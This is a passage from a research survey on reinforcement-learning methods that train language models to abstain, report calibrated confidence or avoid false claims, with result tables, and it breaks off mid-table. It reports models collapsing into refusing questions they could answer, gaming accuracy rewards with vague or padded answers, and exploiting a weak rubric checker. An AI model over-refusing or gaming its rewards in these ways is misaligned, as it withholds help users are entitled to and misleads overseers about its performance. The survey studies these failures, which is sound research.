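*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse with a competent judge. The team trained models with TruthRL's rewards on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Early in training, abstentions rose quickly and correct answers declined. At a batch size of 64, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on every question. From then on, every response earned 0, so all advantages were zero and the model stopped learning.

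Gao and colleagues trace this "abstention trap" to the groups of responses the model produces at the start of training. Most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever it earns a higher reward than a wrong answer, so training pushed the model towards abstention before it had found the correct answers it could give.

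Their remedy changes the rewards according to the group. If at least one response is right, right answers earn +1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use these rewards. The other half give 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, so their groups without a right answer have no effect on the model. In the second stage, all questions use the new rewards.

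| Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL's rewards | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthRL's rewards | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL recovers many right answers but also brings back errors. For Qwen, it adds 14 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, so TruthRL's rewards do better if each wrong answer cancels out a right one. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on both models using a reliability score that penalises heavy abstention more.

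The extra errors are a predictable effect of KARL's rewards. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight attempts will contain at least one right answer 57% of the time. In those groups, an abstention earns no more reward than a wrong answer, so KARL often encourages the model to attempt questions it usually gets wrong.

An even smaller incentive made a search agent refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to search Wikipedia over several steps before answering. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned 0. When a refusal earned 0.05, the agent refused 99.9% of the questions and answered none correctly. By the threshold formula, it should have refused only when its chance of being right was below 5%. With no reward for refusing, the same agent learned to answer 49.3%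 of questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing is much easier than a multi-step search. An untrained agent rarely completes a successful search, so at first it mostly chooses between refusing, for a reward of 0.05, and giving a wrong answer, for a reward of 0.

The collapse occurred only when RL started from the original model. Zhang and colleagues also tried a "cold start", first fine-tuning the agent on 5,000 searches by a stronger model. With a refusal reward of 0.2, this agent refused 23.9% of questions and answered 48.8% correctly. Even with a reward of 0.8, it refused only 44.1%.

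Their own method, AWA-RL, sets a separate refusal reward for each question:

refusal reward = 1 − p^γ − correction

Here p is the share of attempts that an earlier version of the agent got right, and γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, a question that the earlier agent answered correctly 30% of the time has a refusal reward of about 0.21 before the correction. The correction lowers this reward when the agent refuses more often than expected and raises it when the agent refuses less often. After a cold start, the method cut wrong answers from about 44% to 28%, but right answers also fell, from 55.2% to 52.9%. Without a cold start, wrong answers fell from about 49% to 30% and right answers from 49.3% to 45.9%, and the agent did not collapse.

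Models can also have the opposite problem and never learn to abstain, because RL can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the samples. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers on every question in the first stage, abstentions disappeared and the second stage could not bring them back.

### Why the KL penalty may not prevent the collapse

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting behaviour. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, this penalty cannot stop a model from sliding into abstention.

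Let P be the probability that the model attempts a question. A score v inside the model sets this probability, with a high v making an answer likely. Let v₀ be the score before training and β the weight of the KL penalty. For a single question, training moves v in proportion to

P(1 − P) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket, (1 + λ)q − λ, is the average reward for answering. The last part, β(v − v₀), is the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting behaviour. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. So as the model stops answering, both the reward signal that could teach it to answer again and the KL penalty's pull shrink.

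If each question had its own score, the model would still learn the right decision for nearly all of them. Learning can go wrong when questions share the weights that produce the score. Suppose λ is 4.5 and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. On average, answering earns 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one, for an overall loss of about 1.5 points per question. Training makes the model less likely to answer the hard questions and, because the weights are shared, the easy ones too. The average reward still climbs from about −1.5 towards 0, so the training curve appears to show steady progress.

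The KL penalty is also too small to prevent total abstention. If the model initially attempts each question with a probability of 88%, abstaining on everything incurs a penalty of β × ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. Even at β = 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues consider typical, the penalty is about 0.1 points, while attempting 88% of the questions in the example loses about 1.3 points.

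The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The decision to answer depends on an internal signal that all the questions share and that stays within a fixed range.
- Abstaining is an action the model can choose during training.

In the models the proof covers, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. The collapse is not permanent, but recovery can take an extremely long time. The formal result on its speed needs further conditions, which developers can check in their training logs. The proof does not cover ordinary language models, because the same weights control both whether they answer and what they say.

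Che and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B on trivia questions. They required each response to begin with one of two tokens, one leading to an answer and the other to a refusal. They also built the training mixture so that answering every question would lose points.

On 500 questions that the 1.5B model could answer, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it was declining questions it could still answer. This happened in all three runs. In a control experiment, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

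The 7B model collapsed just as quickly, stopped answering for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65. That result comes from a single run. All the tests used one model family and a forced choice at the first token, so they do not show whether a model that writes free-form refusals would collapse in the same way.

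Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical exam questions in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, a study that fits the first condition well. They set λ = 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. Before training, with no option to abstain, Granite 3.3 2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen3 4B answered 67.5%.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen3 4B abstains |
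|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% once the threshold rose above its average accuracy, the point at which answering every question starts to lose points. Qwen's accuracy stayed above every threshold tested, and it showed no such jump. The test set had only about 100 questions, but Granite's increase is far too large to be chance.

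Che and colleagues reconcile their proof with TruthRL's success by noting that TruthRL uses λ = 1 and that its training data may not meet the first condition. This is plausible for Llama with retrieved documents, which had more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG before training. It is less plausible for Qwen without documents, which started with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong and still answered 24.9% correctly after TruthRL. Losing points on average is therefore not enough to cause a collapse, and the proof includes it only as a necessary condition. Gao and colleagues used the same rewards and a similar Qwen model, but their model's right answers fell by half, so the training data and settings matter as well.

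### How group normalisation changes the threshold

In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the extra weight that the developer gave to errors. Suppose the penalty λ for a wrong answer is 4.5, and a group of eight responses contains one answer and seven abstentions, which each score 0. If the answer is right, it scores 1 and its advantage is 2.65. If it is wrong, it scores −4.5 and its advantage is −2.65, so the error counts exactly as much as a right answer would.

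The average push towards answering is therefore proportional to q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which is positive whenever q is above 0.5. A 60% guess loses 1.2 points on average under the developer's rule, but training still makes it more likely. Che and colleagues show that this happens for any λ when answers are rare enough that a group seldom contains more than one. When answers are more common, the size of the penalty matters again and pushes the model back towards abstention. On questions with q between 0.5 and 0.82, the model settles at attempting roughly one response per group, so the group size determines how often it makes guesses that it should withhold. TruthRL avoids this problem because its intended threshold is 0.5.

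The same arithmetic may have contributed to the search agent's collapse. In a group that contains only refusals and wrong answers, rewarding refusals with 0.05 produces the same advantages as rewarding them with 1.

Normalisation also seems to explain why an attempt to let users choose the threshold failed. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the model a random threshold t with each training question and penalised errors by t/(1 − t). The trained model abstained about equally often whatever threshold it received, and it abstained too much even at a threshold of zero. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

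*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause. Most groups contained only one or two different reward values. The model learns nothing from groups with one value, and in groups with two, normalisation removes the effect of the penalty's size. The model therefore received almost no signal that a target of 0.9 differed from a target of 0.1.

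He and colleagues' method, RLEC, still subtracts the group's average but no longer divides by the standard deviation. This leaves very large penalties at high targets, such as 9 points at a target of 0.9, which can dominate training. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a target p by (1 − p)^b and raise b from 0 to 1 during training. Scaling all three rewards by the same factor does not change the threshold.

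With Qwen3 4B, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, the model again behaved the same way for every target.

This result qualifies Che and colleagues' conclusion that developers should remove abstention from training. RLEC keeps abstention as an action and does not collapse. One likely reason is that RLEC mixes lenient targets with strict ones, so answering everything need not lose points on average. Che and colleagues' live tests did not use normalisation and their models still collapsed, so removing normalisation is not enough to prevent collapse.

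### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when people use the system, and can choose a different one for casual trivia than for medical advice. Since the model never abstains in training, it cannot end up producing no answers to learn from.

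The training must reward honest confidence. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine it with a reward for being right, in a method called RLCR:

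reward = outcome − (c − outcome)²

For an answer with probability q of being right, the average reward is

q − q(1 − q) − (c − q)² = q² − (c − q)²

The second term is zero when c equals q, so the model earns the most by reporting its actual chance of being right. The reward is then q², so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, reporting 1 earns 0.20, and reporting 0 earns 0.

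The reward for being right is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could score well by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Che and colleagues recommend giving this reward a weight greater than the 1 used in RLCR. At a weight of 1, the incentive to improve an answer shrinks to nothing as q approaches zero, which leaves little incentive to improve on the hardest questions. Damani and colleagues warn against replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic one, because its penalties have no upper limit and can outweigh the reward for being right.

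Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a version of HotpotQA that supplied eight paragraphs with each question but sometimes left out one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The table compares RLCR with ordinary RL that rewards right answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Model | HotpotQA, right | HotpotQA, calibration error | Six other tests, right | Six other tests, calibration error |
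|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training the model to report its confidence therefore barely reduced its accuracy on HotpotQA. These runs did not test the method with a KL penalty.

Good calibration does not by itself tell a system which answers to withhold. A model that reported 62% confidence in every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA, but no confidence threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. RLCR did somewhat better. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Without a threshold, the RLCR model still answers about 38% of the questions incorrectly.

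Wu and colleagues derived the same reward formula by averaging the penalty rule over all thresholds between 0 and 1. After their attempt with stated thresholds failed, they trained Qwen3 4B to report its confidence on mathematics problems. They withheld answers with confidence below 0.5 and counted a decision as good if the model gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, 78% of its decisions were good, compared with 39% after ordinary RL and 72% for GPT-5, which is much better at mathematics. When no answers were withheld, the trained model got 39.5% of the problems right, slightly more than after ordinary RL.

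Wu and colleagues then tested the same model on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, without further training. Only 5.8% of its answers were correct, but good decisions rose from 14% before training to 54%. The researchers conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The transfer was only partial, however, since the figures imply that the model still gave a wrong answer with at least 50% confidence on 40–46% of the questions.

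Che and colleagues tested a confidence report on the trivia mixture that had made their models stop answering. They used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment does not test confidence that the model states in words. The 1.5B model's coverage at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

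### Confidence on rare facts

He et al. compared RLEC, which receives a target accuracy, p, in the prompt, with RLCR, whose answers they withheld when its reported confidence was below p. The table shows results for Qwen3 30B on three factual tests. "Shortfall" is how far accuracy on attempted questions fell below p, averaged over values of p from 0 to 0.9. In the utility score, a right answer earns 1 − p, a wrong one loses p and an abstention earns 0.

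| Test | Right if it must answer (RLEC / RLCR) | Shortfall (RLEC / RLCR) | Utility score (RLEC / RLCR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, with paragraphs | 66.6% / 66.2% | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.22 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20.0% / 19.1% | 0.21 / 0.27 | −0.02 / −0.17 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 8.3% / 8.9% | 0.37 / 0.37 | −0.13 / −0.31 |

Both methods work well on HotpotQA, where the model can check whether the supplied text supports its answer. On the two tests of memory, both score below zero, so a model that always abstained would have done better. Missing knowledge is the main reason to want a model to abstain, but He et al. explain that errors on SimpleQA often reflect missing knowledge, which leaves less room to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't.

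Another possible explanation is the training data. He and colleagues trained on mathematics and on the version of HotpotQA that leaves out some of the needed paragraphs, so their models could practise abstaining when the supplied text lacked a fact, but not when a factual question came with no text at all. TruthRL trained Qwen 2.5 7B on such questions, using CRAG without documents, and the abstaining carried over to MuSiQue, a set of multi-step factual questions the model had not trained on. Its wrong answers there fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, although its right answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

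Companies have contributed much of this research. ByteDance researchers co-wrote both studies of stated thresholds, Meta researchers co-wrote TruthRL and Alibaba researchers co-wrote the search-agent study. They trained open models with at most 70 billion parameters, well below the frontier, and used questions with short answers that a judge could mark as right or wrong.

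## Can models be rewarded for factual accuracy in long answers and reasoning?

A short answer is easy to score because a grader can compare it with a reference. A long answer, such as a biography, may contain fifty statements, some true and some false, and no reference lists every correct statement it could include. The grader therefore has to divide the text into claims, find evidence on each one and decide whether the evidence supports it.

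People are too slow and expensive to grade the thousands of answers that RL needs. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cite an estimate of $4 per answer for human checking. They used an automatic checker called VeriScore, and cut its time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. Suppose a model writes: "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890, carries trains and was designed by Thomas Telford."

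1. A language model extracts three claims: the opening date, the use and the designer.
2. A program searches Google for pages about each claim.
3. A language model compares each claim with the pages. They support the first two claims but name John Fowler and Benjamin Baker as the designers.
4. The program turns the result, two supported claims out of three, into a reward.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reward the share of supported claims, calculated as F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims, T is the number of all claims, and the added 1 avoids division by zero. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an all-or-nothing reward, the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). The reward is 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer, and 0 otherwise.

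| Answer about the bridge | F/(T + 1) | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims | 0.50 | 0 |
| The two true claims | 0.67 | 1 |
| Only "It carries trains" | 0.50 | 1 |
| The two true claims and one that no document mentions | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |

Both rewards favour leaving Telford out, but Binary RAR gives no credit for detail. A model that is right on 95% of its claims will get every claim right in about 60% of ten-claim answers but only 8% of fifty-claim answers, so this reward makes long answers risky. Both methods use the documents only for grading, and the finished model answers without retrieval.

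### Accurate answers to a different question

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that a model could earn a high reward for accuracy by writing short, vague answers. Rewarding the number of correct claims as well led to another problem. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and went on to give many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore designed a reward with three parts:

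reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the untrained model's, otherwise 0)

The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance and general quality. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of careful reasoning about facts, then trained it by RL on about 4,000 questions. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

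| Reward terms | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
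| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest share of supported claims has the lowest win rate, because it fills its answers with general statements that are true but irrelevant. The relevance term corrected this but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The detail term improved the final result less, and the main model doesn't use it. Even so, the main model's answers contain 23% more supported claims than the untrained model's, possibly because F/(T + 1) already gives slightly higher scores to longer answers. An answer with one correct claim out of one scores 0.5, while an answer with fifty out of fifty scores 0.98.

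Compared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, RL improved usefulness more than accuracy. The DPO version had nearly the same share of supported claims (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. Neither method made the model reliable on hard topics. In biographies, the main model's share of supported claims rose from 26% to only 47%.

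A judge's general preference only roughly measures whether an answer covers what it should. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) proposes listing the information a full answer to each question needs, and rewarding answers for how much of the list they cover. *Baichuan-M3* counters padding by grouping claims that mean the same thing and scoring one from each group. It also adjusts the weight of the factual penalty according to how well the answer performs the medical task.

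### Paying only for answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on real chatbot requests that call for facts. Their checker, Qwen3 32B, compares the whole answer with passages from web pages the team fetched in advance and looks for contradictions, without extracting individual claims. The table compares the 8B model before training with versions trained using either Binary RAR or VeriScore's share of supported claims as the reward. PopQA contains questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

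| Qwen3 8B | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, unsupported claims | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Other long answers, unsupported claims | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| PopQA, wrong answers | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| GPQA, wrong answers | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval, quality of chat answers | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten tests of other skills and knowledge | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

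The paper's summary reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA and GPQA. These are percentage-point drops; in relative terms, wrong answers fell by 62% and 43%. The model achieved this mainly by abstaining, on 55% of PopQA questions and 28% of GPQA questions. The published figures imply that its correct answers also fell, from about 20 to 18 per 100 questions on PopQA and from 49 to 44 on GPQA. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so training had not made it forget the facts.

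In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly learned to leave out incorrect claims.

Surprisingly, the model didn't abstain on everything. "I don't know" gets the same reward as a right answer, so a model that just maximised the reward would answer only when certain. Chen, Asai and colleagues think the KL penalty kept the model answering, although that penalty does not reliably prevent a model from learning to always abstain. The training requests may also have helped, since few were short questions to which a bare "I don't know" is a natural reply.

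The KL penalty did matter in a separate experiment, where a model trained with a weight of 0.001 learned to write very short answers and its chat quality fell. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. The main 8B run used 0.001 without these problems, so the safe value seems to depend on the model or the training run.

The ten other tests cover instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Binary RAR left most scores within a few points of where they started, partly because the team stopped training if any of these skills dropped by more than 10%. The results therefore do not show what longer training would do.

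Besides scoring all-or-nothing, Binary RAR differs from the VeriScore reward in two ways: it checks for contradictions instead of support, and it evaluates the answer as a whole. When the team kept VeriScore but converted its score to 0 or 1 at a cut-off of 0.5, answer quality still suffered. When they rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, the model wrote correct but less relevant statements.

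### Reasoning models and false steps

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers usually train them by RL on mathematics and code. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's share of supported claims was 10 percentage points lower than that of DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without this training. QwQ 32B's share was 13 points lower than Qwen 2.5 32B's. GPT-4o still chose the reasoning models' answers more often, 55% of the time for R1 and 68% for QwQ.

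Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models on three hallucination tests and concluded that RL for reasoning greatly increases hallucination. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered truthfully 53.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 45.2%. But four of the six reasoning models were trained to imitate text written by R1 rather than with this RL, so their errors may come from the imitation. One of them, a 7B model, chose the correct answer from two options on HaluEval only 11.6% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so this score probably reflects unusable replies as well as factual errors. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests, so reasoning training does not always increase hallucination.

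Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. If a model is right once in a hundred attempts, a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong gives it no signal on the other ninety-nine, and the rare success produces a large, erratic update. A model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no signal at all. These arguments better explain why RL may fail to correct errors than why it would add new ones. A more direct explanation for new errors is that a right answer earns the full reward even when the reasoning contains false statements.

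Their method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO), therefore also scores the reasoning. A checker compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question and scores it +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the score for the final answer (1 if correct, 0 if not) plus the average sentence score. FSPO then flips the sign of the advantage for any sentence whose score has the opposite sign. For example, if a response has an advantage of +0.8, the words in a contradicted sentence get −0.8, and if it has an advantage of −0.8, the words in a supported sentence get +0.8.

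Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B base, untrained | 38.2% | 48.0% | 39.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base, FSPO | 58.4% | 83.0% | 52.0% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 26.4% | 36.7% | 12.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FSPO | 41.1% | 67.1% | 42.0% | 86.2% |

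Ordinary RL would have produced some of this improvement. In a separate comparison on HaluEval and a mathematics test, FSPO did better than both RL with the answer reward alone and RL with both rewards but no change of sign. Training on 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions gave weaker HaluEval results than training on 2,000.

### Rewards for individual words

Penalizing a whole answer also penalizes its correct words. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucinations in responses to financial questions with source documents. On average, only 2.8% of the tokens in a response were hallucinated, yet 95% of groups of eight responses contained at least one response with an error.

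*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, RLFH, that rewards each statement separately. The model being trained checks its own answer by dividing it into statements and comparing them with Wikipedia passages. It also rates how informative each statement is from 1 to 5. The reward for truth goes to the last token of the statement, and important statements count for more.

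Across three tests, the average share of supported statements rose from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A single reward for the whole response raised the averages only to 64.7% and 65.1%, so most of the gain came from the finer rewards. Qwen also answered fewer requests for biographies, 59% instead of 73%.

BALTO, designed for answers based on a supplied source, penalises only the words that make a claim false. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", this may be just "11.4%". Each hallucinated token gets an advantage of −1, and each token in a supported claim gets

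number of hallucinated tokens / number of supported tokens

If an answer has 4 hallucinated tokens and 40 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.1, so the rewards and penalties sum to zero. An answer with no errors gets no adjustment, which removes the incentive to pad it with safe facts. When Li and colleagues instead gave every supported token a fixed +1, the share of error-free answers on the financial test fell from 92.5% to 49.6%.

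They compared several rewards using the same claim checker. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of responses without hallucinations. The second is an informativeness score, based on whether the response keeps enough of the information in the untrained model's response. The untrained model's score is set to 100.

| Training | Qwen3 8B, RAGTruth | Qwen3 8B, finance | Qwen3 4B, RAGTruth | Qwen3 4B, finance |
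|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / 100 | 35 / 100 | 62 / 100 | 57 / 100 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 90 / 56 | 90 / 39 | 90 / 21 | 82 / 23 |
| Share of correct claims | 92 / 74 | 92 / 51 | 93 / 51 | 78 / 44 |
| FSPO | 73 / 85 | 59 / 82 | 87 / 57 | 77 / 43 |
| BALTO | 98 / 71 | 93 / 58 | 94 / 57 | 89 / 42 |

The all-or-nothing reward lost more information than the reward based on the share of correct claims in every column. This conflicts with the results for Binary RAR and suggests that much of Binary RAR's success comes from other features, such as its whole-answer check and its broad mix of requests.

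BALTO produced the most error-free answers, but they often contained much less information. Li and colleagues multiply the two measures to get a combined score. With the 4B model, the untrained version scores higher than BALTO on both tests in the table, 62 to 53 on RAGTruth and 57 to 37 on finance. With the 8B model, BALTO scores clearly higher.

### Teaching the missing facts earlier

These rewards mostly teach a model to select from what it knows. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) instead try to replace false beliefs with true ones during an extended pretraining stage. They find the wrong answers that a model favours for each type of question, such as famous cities when the right answer is an obscure one. They then use DPO to lower the probability of the wrong answers relative to the right one, and ordinary next-token training to raise the probability of the right one. Despite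 the method's name, the model learns from prepared pairs, and no new answers are graded during training.

Qwen3 4B's accuracy on PopQA rose from 13.1% to 37.7%, and Qwen3 14B's from 19.4% to 63.4%. But Liu and colleagues trained on PopQA's own questions and answers and describe no separate test set, so these figures measure how well the models memorised facts they had been taught, not whether they became more truthful about anything else. DPO alone lowered the 4B model's accuracy to 9.7%, while next-token training alone raised it to 30.0%. The full method also lowered the 4B model's scores by about 6 points on a reasoning test and 3 on school mathematics.

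### When the evidence or the checker is wrong

Rewards for long answers depend on evidence that may not exist, and the methods treat unsupported claims differently. VeriScore counts them against the answer. RLFH labels them "vague" and is designed to penalise them, FSPO treats them as neutral, and Binary RAR does not penalise them. Suppose a model names the mayor of a small village in 1950, and no page mentions the mayor. VeriScore would discourage the statement even if it were true, while Binary RAR would allow it even if the model had made it up.

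Models do not seem to have exploited this gap in Binary RAR much. Unsupported claims counted as errors in the biography test, and the error rate still fell by 30 points. However, Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped training requests for which they found fewer than three documents, so obscure subjects, where models are most likely to fabricate, received the least correction.

Evidence can also be out of date. RLFH used a copy of Wikipedia from 2023, and Binary RAR used pages saved before training. Training with the 2023 copy would penalise a model for correctly naming an official who took office in 2024, because that copy lists the predecessor. The experiments do not measure how often this happens.

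A reward for agreeing with a source applies even when the source is false. ConFiQA, another BALTO test, deliberately supplies passages that conflict with real-world facts. On ConFiQA, BALTO raised the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that were faithful to the passage from 68% to 98%. This is useful when a user wants the model to follow a document, but it doesn't show that the answers are true.

The checker makes mistakes even with good evidence. People reviewed 90 samples of BALTO's checking and found that about 19% of the claims it flagged were supported, and that it missed about 8% of the unsupported ones. Li and colleagues then added artificial errors to the labels in the financial test. Ignoring 20% of the hallucinated tokens lowered the share of error-free answers from 92.5% to 87.5%. Marking 20% of the supported tokens as hallucinated lowered it to 76.5%, and reduced informativeness from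 58 to 43. The larger drop from false alarms may be partly because supported tokens are far more common, so mislabeling 20% of them adds many more errors.

The choice of checker can also change how much a model writes. When Llama 3.1 8B judged its own statements in RLFH, its biographies averaged 17.3 correct facts, compared with 17.6 before training. When Qwen 2.5 7B was the judge, they averaged 6.8, although the share of supported statements was about the same.

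A checker's systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because a model can learn to exploit them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two checkers that marked answers against a list of criteria during training on medical and scientific questions. The weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of reference models 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, 92%. With the weaker checker, the training reward kept rising sharply while the panel's scores levelled off, whereas the two rose together with the stronger checker. Because the training reward rose in both cases, a developer who tracked only that would have missed the plateau in the panel's scores.

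## How far do instructions in the prompt reduce fabrication?

Most of the remedies so far require training, but anyone can add an instruction to a prompt. It has an effect because the probability of each token depends on all the text before it, so a line that mentions "I don't know" makes that reply more likely. Unlike a trained soft prompt, it needs no access to the model's internals. People use three kinds of instruction, with different effects:

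- A prohibition, such as "don't make it up", forbids invention and often gives the model a reply to use when information is missing.
- A confidence target, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% sure", sets the level of certainty at which the model should answer.
- A demand on the answer, such as "cite only peer-reviewed papers", limits which answers are acceptable. It doesn't mention uncertainty and can make fabrication worse.

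### Forbidding invention

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested how a prohibition affected four models' answers to questions about Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels of about 2 million tokens. They condensed the cycle to various lengths and inserted invented facts about its characters so that the models could not answer from memory. Each quiz had 30 questions, some asking for a stated fact, some for an inference, and some for information that the story did not contain.

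The standard prompt told the model to infer the most logical answer when the story did not state one. The anti-hallucination prompt also told it to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the story neither stated nor implied the answer. It then banned assumptions and hallucinations and ended with "Don't make it up." Because only the anti-hallucination prompt gave the model permission to abstain, the experiment cannot separate the effect of that permission from the effect of the ban.

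Each model answered 100 quizzes with each prompt, covering ten text lengths (up to the model's maximum) and ten positions for the inserted facts. The table shows average percentages, first with the standard prompt and then with the anti-hallucination prompt.

| Model | Longest text (tokens) | Fabricated answers | Stated facts, right | Inferences, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
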